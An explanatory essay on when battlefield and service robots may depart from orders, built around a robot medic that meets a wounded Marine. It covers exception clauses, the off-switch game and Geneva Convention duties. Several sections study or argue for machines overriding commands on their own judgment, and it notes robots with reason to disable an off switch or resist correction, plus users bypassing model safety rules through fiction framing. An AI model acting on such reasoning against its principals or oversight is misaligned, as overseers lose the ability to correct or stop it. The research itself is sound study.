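# When Robots Should Depart from Their Instructions: Battlefield and Service Robots, and How Exceptions Are Specified

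## What does it mean for a robot to depart from its instructions?

Many robots now carry out instructions for minutes or hours without a person steering each movement. An instruction is a command or mission from someone entitled to give it. Sometimes a situation arises in which following the instruction would do harm, break a rule or defeat the instruction's purpose. Researchers have called departing from orders in such cases rebellion, disobedience or non-compliance. "Deviation" is a more neutral word for any deliberate departure. The problem arises for military robots that carry supplies or help casualties, and for service robots that work among the public in homes, hospitals and streets.

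The standard example dates from May 2014 and appears in a Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute press release, *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014). The US Office of Naval Research had just funded Tufts University, Brown University and Rensselaer to study moral competence in robots, under Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts. In the example, a robot medic whose general job is to help wounded American soldiers has been specially assigned to take urgently needed medication to a nearby field hospital. On the way it comes upon a Marine with a fractured femur. Should it delay the mission to help?

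Suppose the robot stops, examines the Marine, and determines that bleeding inside the thigh could be fatal without traction, a steady pull that holds the broken leg in line. Traction will also cause intense pain, so the robot has to decide whether it may inflict that pain. By leaving its route to treat a patient, the robot has taken on decisions that its delivery order doesn't cover.

The medic already has a standing duty to treat the wounded, so stopping for the Marine would break its special order but follow its general one. How far it departs from the special order depends on the account. In Rensselaer's version, stopping would cause a delay. In Route Fifty's *Can we delegate moral decisions to robots?* (2014), a trade-press account, the robot would drop its cargo and carry the soldier instead, leaving the hospital with nothing.

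The Navy had suggested wounded comrades as a research theme before Scheutz used one as an example. Paul Bello, the programme officer, invited such work in the Office of Naval Research's *Broad Agency Announcement* for fiscal year 2013, a call for proposals with a first deadline in October 2012. The announcement asked for machine moral reasoning for cases where norms such as the rules of warfare "don't adequately determine a unique course of action", and it suggested injured teammates and casualty evacuation as themes for a demonstration. Bello told Tucker (2014), in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, that even unarmed machines may have to make moral decisions, such as whom to evacuate or treat first in a disaster.

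Tucker put the grant at $7.5 million over five years. The team meant to isolate the elements of human moral competence through theory and experiment, model them in formal logic, and build them into a robot's control architecture, the software that connects perception, language, planning and movement. Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer would supply the logic, with a fast ethical check on every decision and slower reasoning when the check flagged a problem. Scheutz wanted the finished architecture to allow a "dynamic override of planned actions", in which moral reasoning could displace a step the robot had already planned. On its project page, Tufts University promised demonstrations of robots acting ethically amid "shifting conditions, conflicting goals, and competing values".

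Service robots face the same kind of choice. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell et al., 2026) describes a nurse robot whose patient asks for a glass of water. Another patient nearby is showing signs of cardiac arrest, and that patient's own robot is not close by. The nurse robot leaves the water and goes to the patient in distress. Hardly anyone would object, since the first patient only stays thirsty for a few minutes, whereas the medic may be trading one life against others. But the nurse robot still has to distinguish cardiac arrest from sleep, determine that no other helper is coming, and be able to help when it arrives.

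### Refusal and diversion

A deviation is a refusal if the robot declines a command, or stops carrying it out, and does nothing else instead. It is a diversion if the robot interrupts or abandons its task to do something different. The usual model of refusal is the guide dog. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a handler telling the dog to go forward and the dog staying put because it perceives a vehicle. The nurse robot and the medic who stops are examples of diversion. Neither term covers accidents. Mirsky points out that a machine that misinterprets its instruction may look rebellious, but it has not considered the order and decided against it.

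The guide dog's task is easier in one respect, because standing still at the kerb is safe. *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, a chapter by Scheutz, considers what happens when standing still is not safe. Suppose a robot has the rule "in situation *S*, do action *A*", and its designer learns that *A* is wrong in *S*.

1. The cheap repair is a list of impermissible actions. The rule becomes "in *S*, do *A* unless *A* is on the list". The robot can now refuse, and it waits for the situation to change.
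2. Waiting may itself be wrong, as it would be beside a bleeding Marine. The designer can put "no action" on the list too, which forces the robot into some other action *B*.
3. *B* may also be wrong. So the designer rewrites the rule: collect every action that is available in *S* and not on the list, and do the best of them.
4. If everything available is on the list, inaction included, the collection is empty. The rule returns nothing and the robot stands still, which the list forbids.

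The designer needs only a list at the first step, but from the third step on, the robot needs a ranking of everything else it might do. Robots commonly choose between actions by a utility score, which adds up expected benefits and costs. This is a poor ranking because nothing guarantees that the score reflects how serious a wrong is. Scheutz imagines the same robot with two different settings for its non-moral costs. With one setting, it carries a severely wounded person straight to hospital, and with the other, it calls for help and waits because carrying the person would use too much energy. The score can therefore favor waiting even though saving energy doesn't justify risking a death. Adding moral values to the score leaves open how much they should count against energy or time, and the answer may change with the situation.

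A diversion also leaves the original task unfinished. The medicine is still in the cargo bay while the robot tends the leg, so the robot must judge when the new task is done and whether the old one is still worth resuming.

*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) reports simulations that give some idea of the drawbacks of refusal, and of a third response besides refusal and diversion. Five drones had to reach separate destinations on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with ten hazard zones that could vanish and reappear elsewhere. The drones had a directive, which is a true-or-false test on the state of the world, in this case whether the drone was inside a hazard zone. One type of agent ignored the directive. Another stopped when its next move would break the directive, and waited for a new command. The last looked for another route to the same destination.

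| Agent | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the directive | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Stops and waits | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Replans towards the same goal | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The set-up nearly guarantees the zeros, since the agents test each move before making it and no zone ever appears on top of a drone. The number of destinations reached is more informative. Agents that could only stop failed to reach at least half of theirs. Replanning recovered most of those, helped by a map that always left a gap between zones. A drone that takes a longer route is still carrying out its instruction, provided that nobody specified the route. When there was no way round, as in a game version where a monster sat on the gold that the agent was sent to collect, the replanning agent gave up the task, which is a refusal. None of these agents took up a different task.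 Muñoz-Avila and colleagues contrast them with earlier "rebel agents" that generated a new goal when they met such a conflict, as the medic would need to do.

Refusal can also be a drastic choice, even when it keeps a robot on its assigned task. Scheutz describes a military transport vehicle that already has wounded people on board when missing soldiers call it to come back for them behind enemy lines. It refuses because of the risk and continues its task, and the soldiers may die as a result.

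### Norms, exceptions and who writes them

A norm is a rule of law, ethics, safety or custom that the robot's makers want it to respect. Bertram Malle, the psychologist on the Navy project, told an interviewer for Brown University (2014) that moral competence begins with knowing and following the norms of one's community. It also requires noticing when others break them and having the vocabulary to justify a breach or apologise for it. Obeying legitimate orders is itself a norm, so a deviation can need justifying even when it turns out well.

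A norm conflict occurs when a robot cannot satisfy all the norms that apply to it. Scheutz's example is a care robot in the home of a largely immobile person, who wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot has to keep the patient's pain low, but it also has to consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug, and the wireless link is down. It knows that the drug would be harmless in this case. Giving the drug would break the consultation rule, while withholding it would leave the patient in needless pain.

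A designer could remove this conflict by adding an exception clause to the rule. This is the "unless" part, which logicians call a defeater, and it cancels or replaces the normal response. For example, the robot might have to consult the supervisor before giving medication unless the supervisor is out of reach and the drug is safe for this patient. It is less clear that the designer should add this clause. A care provider might prefer that a patient occasionally spend a night in avoidable pain than have a fleet of robots dispense drugs without approval whenever the network fails.

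Isaac Asimov's Second Law of Robotics, from the 1940s, is an early fictional rule of this kind. It requires a robot to obey human orders except where they conflict with the First Law, which forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The exception does not help the medic, because inaction would let people come to harm both on the road and at the hospital. Mirsky adds that "no harm" has no good definition for real systems.

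Designers can authorise an exception in advance, or the robot can find one for itself. Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist, described a similar distinction to Tucker in 2014. With "operational morality", the people in charge can foresee every situation and program the right response to each. With "functional morality", they cannot predict what the robot will meet, so it has to do some ethical reasoning of its own. If the medic's commanders had told it to stop for any life-threatening injury unless the hospital had marked the medicine as critical, stopping for the Marine would depart from the delivery order but not from what its commanders wanted. Without such a clause, the robot has to work out from general norms that it should depart from this particular order. Bringsjord thought that robots in war would need to be able to do this, since no finite set of rules could cover everything that happens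 there.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, told Tucker that the project was unlikely to produce a moral robot. Sharkey argued that a machine given ethical rules would follow its designer's idea of ethics without caring about it. This is a serious objection to exceptions that the robot finds for itself, but a much weaker one to authorised exceptions, which are meant to follow the designer's idea. Sharkey called scheduling help for wounded soldiers a good example, and was mainly alarmed that such a system might be extended to weapons.

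In practice, the distinction between following an authorised exception and acting on the robot's own judgment blurs. Designers can authorise an exception such as "unless someone's life is in danger" beforehand, but the robot must still judge on the spot whether it applies.

An override is a human decision that makes the robot comply after it has refused or diverted. (In Scheutz's "dynamic override", by contrast, the robot's moral reasoning overrides its plan.) A fallback is a behaviour fixed in advance for cases the robot cannot handle, such as stopping, returning to base or calling a human. Designers like fallbacks because they require little of the machine, but a fallback can fail when it is needed. The care robot's fallback is to call the supervisor, and its problem arose because the link was dead. A working radio would help the medic a great deal, since the hospital could say how long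 it can wait for the medicine. Without one, a medic whose only fallback is to stop would stay beside the Marine with the medicine on board, helping neither the Marine nor the hospital.

### Three questions about the same robot

Three questions about a deviation are easily confused: whether it is right, whether anyone can specify it, and whether anyone can check it. The answers can differ for the same robot.

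Whether the robot medic should stop is a moral and legal question, but it also depends on who knows what. Its commanders may know that several patients are waiting for the medicine, while the robot sees only one Marine. Someone could reasonably hold that it should never stop.

Even if everyone agrees that the robot should stop for a life-threatening wound, somebody still has to write that exception in a form a machine can apply. "Stop for the wounded" is too broad, because the robot would halt its delivery for a sprained wrist, while "stop for a fractured femur" is too narrow, because the robot would pass someone with a chest wound.

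Even if the wording is also settled, the robot may still misjudge what is in front of it. It can make a false stop, which is a deviation when no real exception existed, or it can miss an exception and carry on when it should have deviated. Looking for such errors is part of verification, which means showing by proof or test that a system meets its specification.

A system can pass verification and still do the wrong thing if its specification was wrong or incomplete. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built two types of agent to follow directives, and neither ever broke one. But the directives came from outside, and the method assumes nothing about their source or quality. When two directives apply at once, the current version picks one arbitrarily. A robot medic built that way, with one directive against late delivery and another against passing a dying Marine, would continue to the hospital or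 stop for the Marine depending on which directive its program happened to check first.

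## Should a robot ever depart from its instructions?

The medic robot's makers have to decide which departures from orders to allow, or its choice will depend on an accident of programming. They have four main options. The robot could only ever comply or stop. It could also refuse orders it judges harmful, but not do anything else instead. It could do something else, but only under exceptions that people wrote beforehand. Or it could do something else whenever the purpose of the order, or a more important duty, requires it.

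### Comply or stop

Microsoft has taken the strictest of these positions for its AI models. Its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), and Microsoft is still asking for feedback on it (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026).

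Suleyman had given the reasoning earlier in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, where he rejected systems with "high degrees of autonomy" in favour of AI that stays "within limits". Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* also insists on human control, but makes the weaker demand that people be able to override AI systems and shut them down promptly. A robot that departs from its instructions on its own initiative could meet that demand, as long as someone can call it back.

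Microsoft wrote its code for software models, so applying it to a robot requires a further argument. The natural argument is that a machine is a tool, and people value a tool because they can predict what it will do. An officer who sends medicine by robot can plan for the robot either to arrive or to stop. If the robot may also take up errands of its own, the officer and everyone waiting for a delivery have to plan for those too.

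On this view, the robot medic drives past the Marine. Nothing prevents it from completing the delivery, so it has no reason to stop, although it can report what it saw. The Marine may then die a few metres from a machine that could have helped. The comparison with software is also weaker than it looks, because a failed coding task usually leaves the files unchanged and a person can try again, while a failed delivery leaves the medicine on the road and patients waiting for it.

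### Refuse but do not divert

A robot that may refuse an order has to judge the order first, which a comply-or-stop robot does not do. Mirsky credits early work on this to Gordon Briggs and Scheutz, whose robot weighs competing goals, social obligations and likely consequences before it accepts a command, and can explain why it refuses. Such refusals already occur in shared control. Mirsky's examples include a wheelchair that combines its user's steering with the goal of navigating safely, and remotely operated robots that may detect an obstacle the operator cannot see.

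Allowing a robot to refuse an instruction, but not to act on its own initiative, is attractive because a person still makes the next decision. The robot only has to recognise that one act would be wrong, without working out what would be best instead.

How well disobedience works depends heavily on the circumstances, and the guide dog's are unusually favorable. The dog perceives a car that its handler cannot. The handler is holding the harness and can give a new command within seconds, so a mistaken refusal does little harm. The dog also refuses for the handler's sake, and the handler would withdraw the command on learning about the car. The medic also perceives something its commander does not, but the commander may be out of reach, a mistake may kill someone, and the disobedience would benefit someone other than the person who gave the order.

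Guide dogs do more than refuse commands. Mirsky points out that a dog will also pull its handler away from an obstacle, briefly taking control of the path. The dog and handler are still going to the same place, so this isn't a diversion.

The right to refuse makes little difference to the Marine. If the Marine lay in its path, the robot medic could refuse to drive on. But if the road is clear, refusing to deliver the medicine does nothing to stop the bleeding, so the robot drives past, as it would under the stricter rule.

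### Divert only under written exceptions

The robot needs permission to depart from its instructions in order to help the Marine. Its commanders can grant that permission in advance, as in the "operational morality" that Wallach described. They could write it as a SLEEC rule, which has the form "when X then Y unless Z" and draws on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms.

The main argument for this approach is that a person remains answerable for each exception. Mirsky argues for more disobedience overall, but the limits she proposes come close to this position. A surgical robot might act on its own in an emergency, but its developers should control the thresholds for doing so. She also wants clearly defined boundaries on what a machine may do by itself. She would start with fully cooperative work, such as guiding a blind person, before moving to anything like law enforcement.

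She is cautious partly because people may exploit a capacity to disobey. Users already get language models to bypass their safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction, and a mechanism for overriding instructions gives them another way to misuse the system. Similarly, an enemy who learned that the medic stops for casualties could halt deliveries by putting a casualty, or someone pretending to be one, on the road. Written exceptions let commanders see in advance what an enemy could exploit, though they don't remove the danger.

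A written exception can also go out of date. If the medic robot may stop only when its cargo is not marked "critical", its choice depends on a decision the hospital made before the robot set out. Since then, the patient who needed the medicine may have died, or three more may have arrived.

### Divert when the purpose requires it

Mirsky argues that requiring strict obedience from machines limits what they can contribute as teammates, especially where a machine's judgment is better than its user's. Most work on cooperative machines, by contrast, assumes that they should do their best to follow instructions. Mirsky assumes that each machine has a "persistent mission", a standing goal that outlasts any single command, and she considers disobedience justified when it serves that mission.

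Mirsky's robot would do more than reject bad commands. Suppose a blind person tells a guide robot to take the next turn. The turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing that the person cannot safely manage. A robot that checks one command at a time would turn, while Mirsky's would first propose another route to the same destination that avoids the crossing. The five-step model she developed with Peter Stone also ends in mediation, where the robot can suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or override the command.

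She adapts her scale of agency from the levels of vehicle autonomy, and each level allows a different kind of disobedience.

| Level | What the machine decides | Example of disobedience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, no autonomy | Nothing; it runs a fixed routine | None, though a fault may look like rebellion |
| L1, support | What to suggest to the user | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user dismissed the suggestion |
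| L2, occasional autonomy | How to do well-defined sub-tasks | A robotic vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in its path |
| L3, limited autonomy | Everything in some conditions, and when to hand back control | A surgical robot pauses a human surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| L4, full autonomy under constraints | Everything, subject to constraints and human override | A warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to take explosives away from a fire |
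| L5, full autonomy | Everything, in all conditions | A digital agronomist turns the farm over to a crop outside its mission |

A robot medic that leaves its route to help the Marine belongs at L4, with the warehouse robot. In 2025 Mirsky found that disobedience at L4 and above was uncommon in existing machines. Most of her L3 examples came from navigation, where the goal is clear, the rules are well defined and sensor feedback is immediate. A robot that stops for a casualty starts with a navigation problem but then faces a medical one, which has none of these advantages.

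Mirsky's case also assumes that a machine's objectives align fully with those of its human teammates, which is where she asks researchers to begin. The medic's commander presumably wants the Marine to live, so stopping could serve the commander's purpose even though it breaks the order. If the commander cared less about the survival of the person on the road, the robot could no longer appeal to that purpose. It would need a duty of its own that outranked the order, and Mirsky's argument does not include one.

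### What is it worth to let a human decide?

A robot that is considering departing from its instructions can often ask first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when it has reason to ask. In the paper's model, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can take a particular action immediately, without consulting the human; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. The action has a value *U*, which the human knows but the robot does not, and being off has a value of zero.

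The medic's choice fits this form. The action is leaving the route to treat the Marine, and continuing the delivery has a value of zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that treating the Marine is worth +10 if the hospital can wait and −20 if it cannot, and that the robot estimates a 0.6 probability that the hospital can wait.

- Treat the Marine without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Drive on without asking: 0
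- Ask, and do as the hospital decides: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is the best option because a hospital that always judges correctly will say yes exactly when treating the Marine is the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a human who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot defers because the human's answer is useful information and asking carries no penalty in this game, so it needs no built-in respect for authority.

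But if the hospital gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whichever answer is right, then asking is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This falls below zero when *e* exceeds 3/7, about 0.43. Above that rate, the robot should drive on without asking. It still shouldn't divert to treat the Marine, because doing so without asking is worth −2.

The more confident the robot is, the lower the human error rate at which it should act alone. If it is 90 per cent sure that the hospital can wait, treating the Marine without asking is worth 7, while asking is worth 9 − 11*e*, so the robot acts alone when the error rate is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. A robot that was completely certain would act alone if the human made any errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Because the car's goal is clear and the toddler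 is a poor judge of driving, giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

A fixed error rate may be too pessimistic, since people tend to take more care when more is at stake. The original paper therefore assumes the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more erratic decisions. With β = 10 in the first version of the medic's problem, the hospital wrongly forbids a good diversion 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allows a harmful one only 12 per cent of the time. Asking is then worth about 3.4. This is only one model of human error, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxes it.

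When the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative has a compact form:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of approving an action rises with its value, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain of the action's value (large σ²) and the human's approval depends strongly on that value (large π′). It is less worthwhile when the robot already estimates that the action is clearly good or bad (large |μ|) and the human is likely to overrule it (large P(C)).

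Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that artificially increasing a robot's doubt about itself makes it more willing to defer but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose among. A robot medic that could treat the Marine, carry the Marine to hospital, call for help or drive on would lose more usefulness than a robot with a single decision to make.

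The result also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot that could learn about *U* some other way might have reason to disable its switch, find out, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds Carey's objection that a robot that starts with wrong beliefs about the human's values or rationality can keep resisting correction, even within the framework built to prevent this.

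### Imperfect orders and imperfect models

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the human decides whether to allow it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reverses the roles, so that the human gives orders and the robot chooses whether to follow them. In the paper's simulations, the robot picked one of ten actions at each step. Each action's value was a weighted sum of its ten measurable features. The human knew the weights but sometimes ordered an inferior action. One robot did whatever the human ordered. Another estimated the weights from all the orders so far and chose the action with the highest estimated value.

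They prove that an ideal robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the human never errs. Many imperfect orders together are better evidence of what the person wants than the latest order alone. The more erratic the human, the more the robot eventually gains, though the gain takes longer because erratic orders are poor evidence. All of the gain comes from disobedience, since a robot that follows an order does exactly as well as the obedient robot would.

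This is the best formal support for robots that act on a person's purpose instead of the literal command, but it assumes that the robot's model has the right features. When Milli and colleagues removed some features from the model, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could serve the human worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but it still reached the maximum gain in the end.

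A robot medic could have this fault. Suppose its model covers bleeding, distance and fuel but omits the patients at the hospital who need the medicine. The robot would then treat an order to drive past a dying Marine as a mistake and confidently disobey it.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. Meanwhile, it calculates how often it would have followed a person's first order if it had relied on its own estimate. With a sound model of the type they used, the robot should follow nearly all first orders, so frequent disagreement suggests that something is missing, and the robot stays obedient. In the simulation, this robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that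 robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should, for now, "err on the side of obedience".

The medic's problem is harder than the simulated robot's. It may have hundreds of delivery orders to learn from, but few or none given with a casualty in view, and a trial period of routine deliveries would not reveal a feature that matters only when a Marine is lying in the road. The human's errors also differ. In the simulation, the human can see the whole situation but sometimes makes mistakes. The medic's commander may reason perfectly and still give an order that no longer fits the situation, because nobody has reported the Marine.

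### When each side knows something the other does not

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) changed the off-switch game so that the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. They found that even a machine that works for a perfectly rational human and shares that human's goals should sometimes act without asking.

In one example, an assistant has to delete files on a computer that runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only the human knows which version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

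| Computer | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human must answer without knowing whether the code is old or new. The best the human can do is refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because old code is harmless enough to run without permission and the human can infer from a request that the code is new.

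In general, whoever knows everything the other knows can make the decision alone. Neither the robot medic nor the hospital is in that position, since the robot sees the wound and the hospital knows its patients. A good radio link would solve this, because the robot could send its camera images and readings and let the hospital decide, or the hospital could send its list of patients and let the robot decide. A poor link is less straightforward. Garber and colleagues show that with a little communication, the best policy can have the robot defer less than it would with none.

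Designers could insist on deference anyway. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in an adapted one-step version of this game, a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the machine lets people correct it or turn it off. Such guarantees may be worth having, but they can lead to worse results. In the file-deletion game, an assistant that always waited would give up 0.75 points per round.

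Asking can also fail because the human misunderstands the request. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect a failing bracket. The human operator can't see the fault and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. By the operator's values, the grasp is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, which averages out at +49, so the operator would approve it even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. Because the robot predicts approval, it makes the grasp without asking, with a 70 per cent chance of toppling the stack into the aisle.

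Tong's remedy is for the robot to ask only when it has detected danger, and for the operator to know this. The operator can then treat a request as a warning and stop the grasp. With these numbers, the change gains 96 points on average over never asking. A robot medic needs a similar understanding with its hospital. If it calls about every sprained ankle, busy staff will learn to answer "keep going" without thinking. Tong's robot could only act or ask, however, and a robot with the right to refuse could have left the item on the shelf.

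### The medic with and without a radio

In all these games except Tong's, the robot can get the human's answer without any penalty, and Garber and colleagues note that the original result depends on this. For the medic, waiting does harm, because the Marine keeps bleeding and the medicine arrives later. Suppose that asking loses 2 points on the earlier scale, and that an answer comes in time with probability *r*. If none comes, the robot drives on. Asking is then worth 6*r* − 2, which beats driving straight on only if *r* is greater than one third. The robot should therefore ask if the link is reliable, but not if it is dead, because asking would then only waste time that both the Marine and the hospital need.

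If the hospital answers, most of the disagreement between the four positions disappears. Even a comply-or-stop robot can follow a new order to treat the Marine. Only a robot that acts on weightier duties might still divert after the hospital says no. To do so, it would have to believe that the hospital was wrong about its own patients, whom the robot cannot see.

The positions part when no answer comes.

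| What the robot may do | The medic's choice with no answer |
| --- | --- |
| Comply or stop | Delivers the medicine |
| Refuse but not divert | Delivers the medicine, since refusing would not treat the Marine |
| Divert under written exceptions | Treats the Marine if an exception covers the injury and the cargo, and otherwise delivers |
| Divert when purpose or duty requires it | Treats the Marine if it judges that the benefit outweighs the risk to the hospital |

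With the earlier values, a robot that decides for itself should stop only if it puts the chance that the hospital can wait above two thirds. It might base this estimate on the type of medicine, the time of the last message or the number of other deliveries that day. It should also allow for the possibility of misjudging the wound. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure the hospital can wait, and a false alarm gains nothing but delays the medicine just as long. Stopping is then worthwhile only if more than half of the injuries it classes as life-threatening really are. If the robot cannot apply traction, stopping is worth very little, however good its judgment is.

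Someone also has to choose the values +10 and −20, which express how bad a death at the hospital is compared with a death on the road. If a late delivery were only as bad as treating the Marine is good, the threshold would drop from two thirds to one half. With written exceptions, commanders make this comparison before the robot leaves. A robot that follows purpose or duty has to make it on the road, using whatever its makers taught it about the value of each life.

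## What do the law of war and military doctrine ask of a robot that meets a wounded soldier?

Commanders can't set the robot medic's values to whatever numbers they like, because the law of war already settles part of the comparison. The main treaty is the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces on land and binds every state.

### Duties to the wounded

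Article 15 of the Convention requires the parties to a conflict to take "all possible measures", at all times and without delay, to search for the wounded, collect them and see that they get adequate care. Article 12 requires a party to care for any wounded soldiers in its power, whatever their nationality, and forbids it to wilfully leave them without medical help. Both articles cover wounded enemy soldiers. Under Article 12, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one patient before another.

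By this standard, the robot's general task in Rensselaer's example, helping wounded American soldiers, is too narrow. If the robot stopped for a Marine with a broken femur but drove past an enemy soldier with the same injury, its makers would have built in a ranking that the Convention forbids. An exception clause that covers only "friendly casualties" has the same defect. When commanders assign values to a death on the road and a death at the hospital, they have to base them on medical need.

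Under the Convention, the Marine and the hospital patients waiting for the medicine are both owed care, so neither automatically comes first. If the Marine will bleed to death within the hour and the patients can wait until evening, urgency favors the Marine. Strictly, the urgency rule governs the order in which carers treat patients, so applying it to a delivery vehicle's route extends it slightly. A commander who expects the robot to be destroyed if it stops on that road can also reasonably say that stopping is not a "possible" measure.

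These duties fall on the parties to the conflict, which act through their personnel. The robot, like an ambulance, is equipment and has no duties of its own, so the law governs what the people who send it must arrange. They have some choice in how to do this. If the robot drives on but reports the Marine's position, and a medical team can arrive in time, its side has probably done what Article 15 requires. If nobody else can come and the robot can apply traction, its side will find it much harder to claim to have taken all possible measures.

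Which measures are possible depends on the equipment, so better robots should raise the standard. A supply vehicle that can't tell a body from a rock can't help search for the wounded, but one that can recognise a casualty and has a radio can at least send a report, which takes seconds and doesn't require departing from orders. Armies already use ground robots to evacuate casualties, so collecting the wounded by robot is becoming a possible measure too.

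Leaving the route can also affect the robot's own legal protection. Article 35 protects vehicles that carry the wounded or medical equipment in the same way as mobile medical units, which the enemy may not attack. A unit loses this protection if its side uses it for acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian duties, normally after an unheeded warning from the enemy. Stopping for a wounded soldier is plainly humanitarian, but bringing ammunition to a unit that has run short or scouting enemy positions for nearby troops is not.

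A clause such as "divert to help soldiers in need" is therefore riskier for a medical robot than for an ordinary cargo truck, which has no special protection to lose. Even the video link that would let the hospital judge the Marine's wound needs some care, because the robot is doing reconnaissance if the same images also feed a targeting system.

### What soldiers do when orders stop fitting

Armies expect orders to go out of date. Under what the US Army calls mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, together called the commander's intent, and leaves subordinates considerable freedom in how to achieve it. They may depart from the detailed plan when it no longer fits the situation, provided that they stay within the intent and tell the commander when they can. A human medic with the same cargo might understand the intent as keeping the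 unit's casualties alive through the night, which covers the Marine as well as the hospital.

Commanders can keep a statement of intent short because their subordinates share their training and know many things that nobody writes down, for instance that losing the vehicle would endanger next week's patients. A programmer can easily store the statement in a robot, but a robot without this knowledge is like Milli and colleagues' simulated robots with features missing from their model, which disobeyed more often than they should have. Mission command also relies on trust, which a commander builds by watching how a subordinate makes decisions. Through its ASIMOV programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is looking for ways to measure something comparable in machines.

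Soldiers must also refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to kill prisoners. Under US military law, obedience is no defence if the soldier knew that the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The standard is high because armies also punish soldiers who disobey lawful orders. This duty hardly helps the medic, because an order to deliver medicine is lawful and doesn't become manifestly unlawful when a casualty appears beside the road. The duty would apply to an order to leave all enemy wounded to die.

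But it does count against robots that always obey. A commander who wants to commit a crime normally needs the cooperation of soldiers who are legally bound to refuse. If obedient machines replace those soldiers, that safeguard disappears. A robot could restore a little of it by refusing orders on a fixed list, but only in flagrant cases its makers had anticipated.

Most conflicts of duty are less clear-cut than an order to kill prisoners. For these, the US Army's *Soldier's Guide* of 2004 has a decision procedure, which St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, summarise in a technical note for the Army Research Laboratory. The soldier defines the problem, identifies the relevant rules and values, works out possible courses of action, and puts each through four tests:

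1. **Rules.** Does it break an absolute prohibition? Torture is ruled out even if it would save lives.
2. **Effects.** Do the bad effects outweigh the good? Racing a train to a crossing saves a little time at the risk of a fatal crash.
3. **Circumstances.** Does the situation favor one of the conflicting values? A soldier whose friend has missed a formation should report the truth, because duty to the unit outweighs the friendship.
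4. **"Gut check".** Does it seem right, and does it uphold Army values?

If several options pass the tests, the soldier picks the one that fits them best. The guide's example for the gut check resembles the medic's problem. A soldier comes upon a traffic accident where several vehicles have already pulled over. Stopping may add to the congestion, but it helps ensure the injured get care, and the guide favors stopping. The medic's case is hard because the medic is carrying something urgent, while the soldier in this example isn't.

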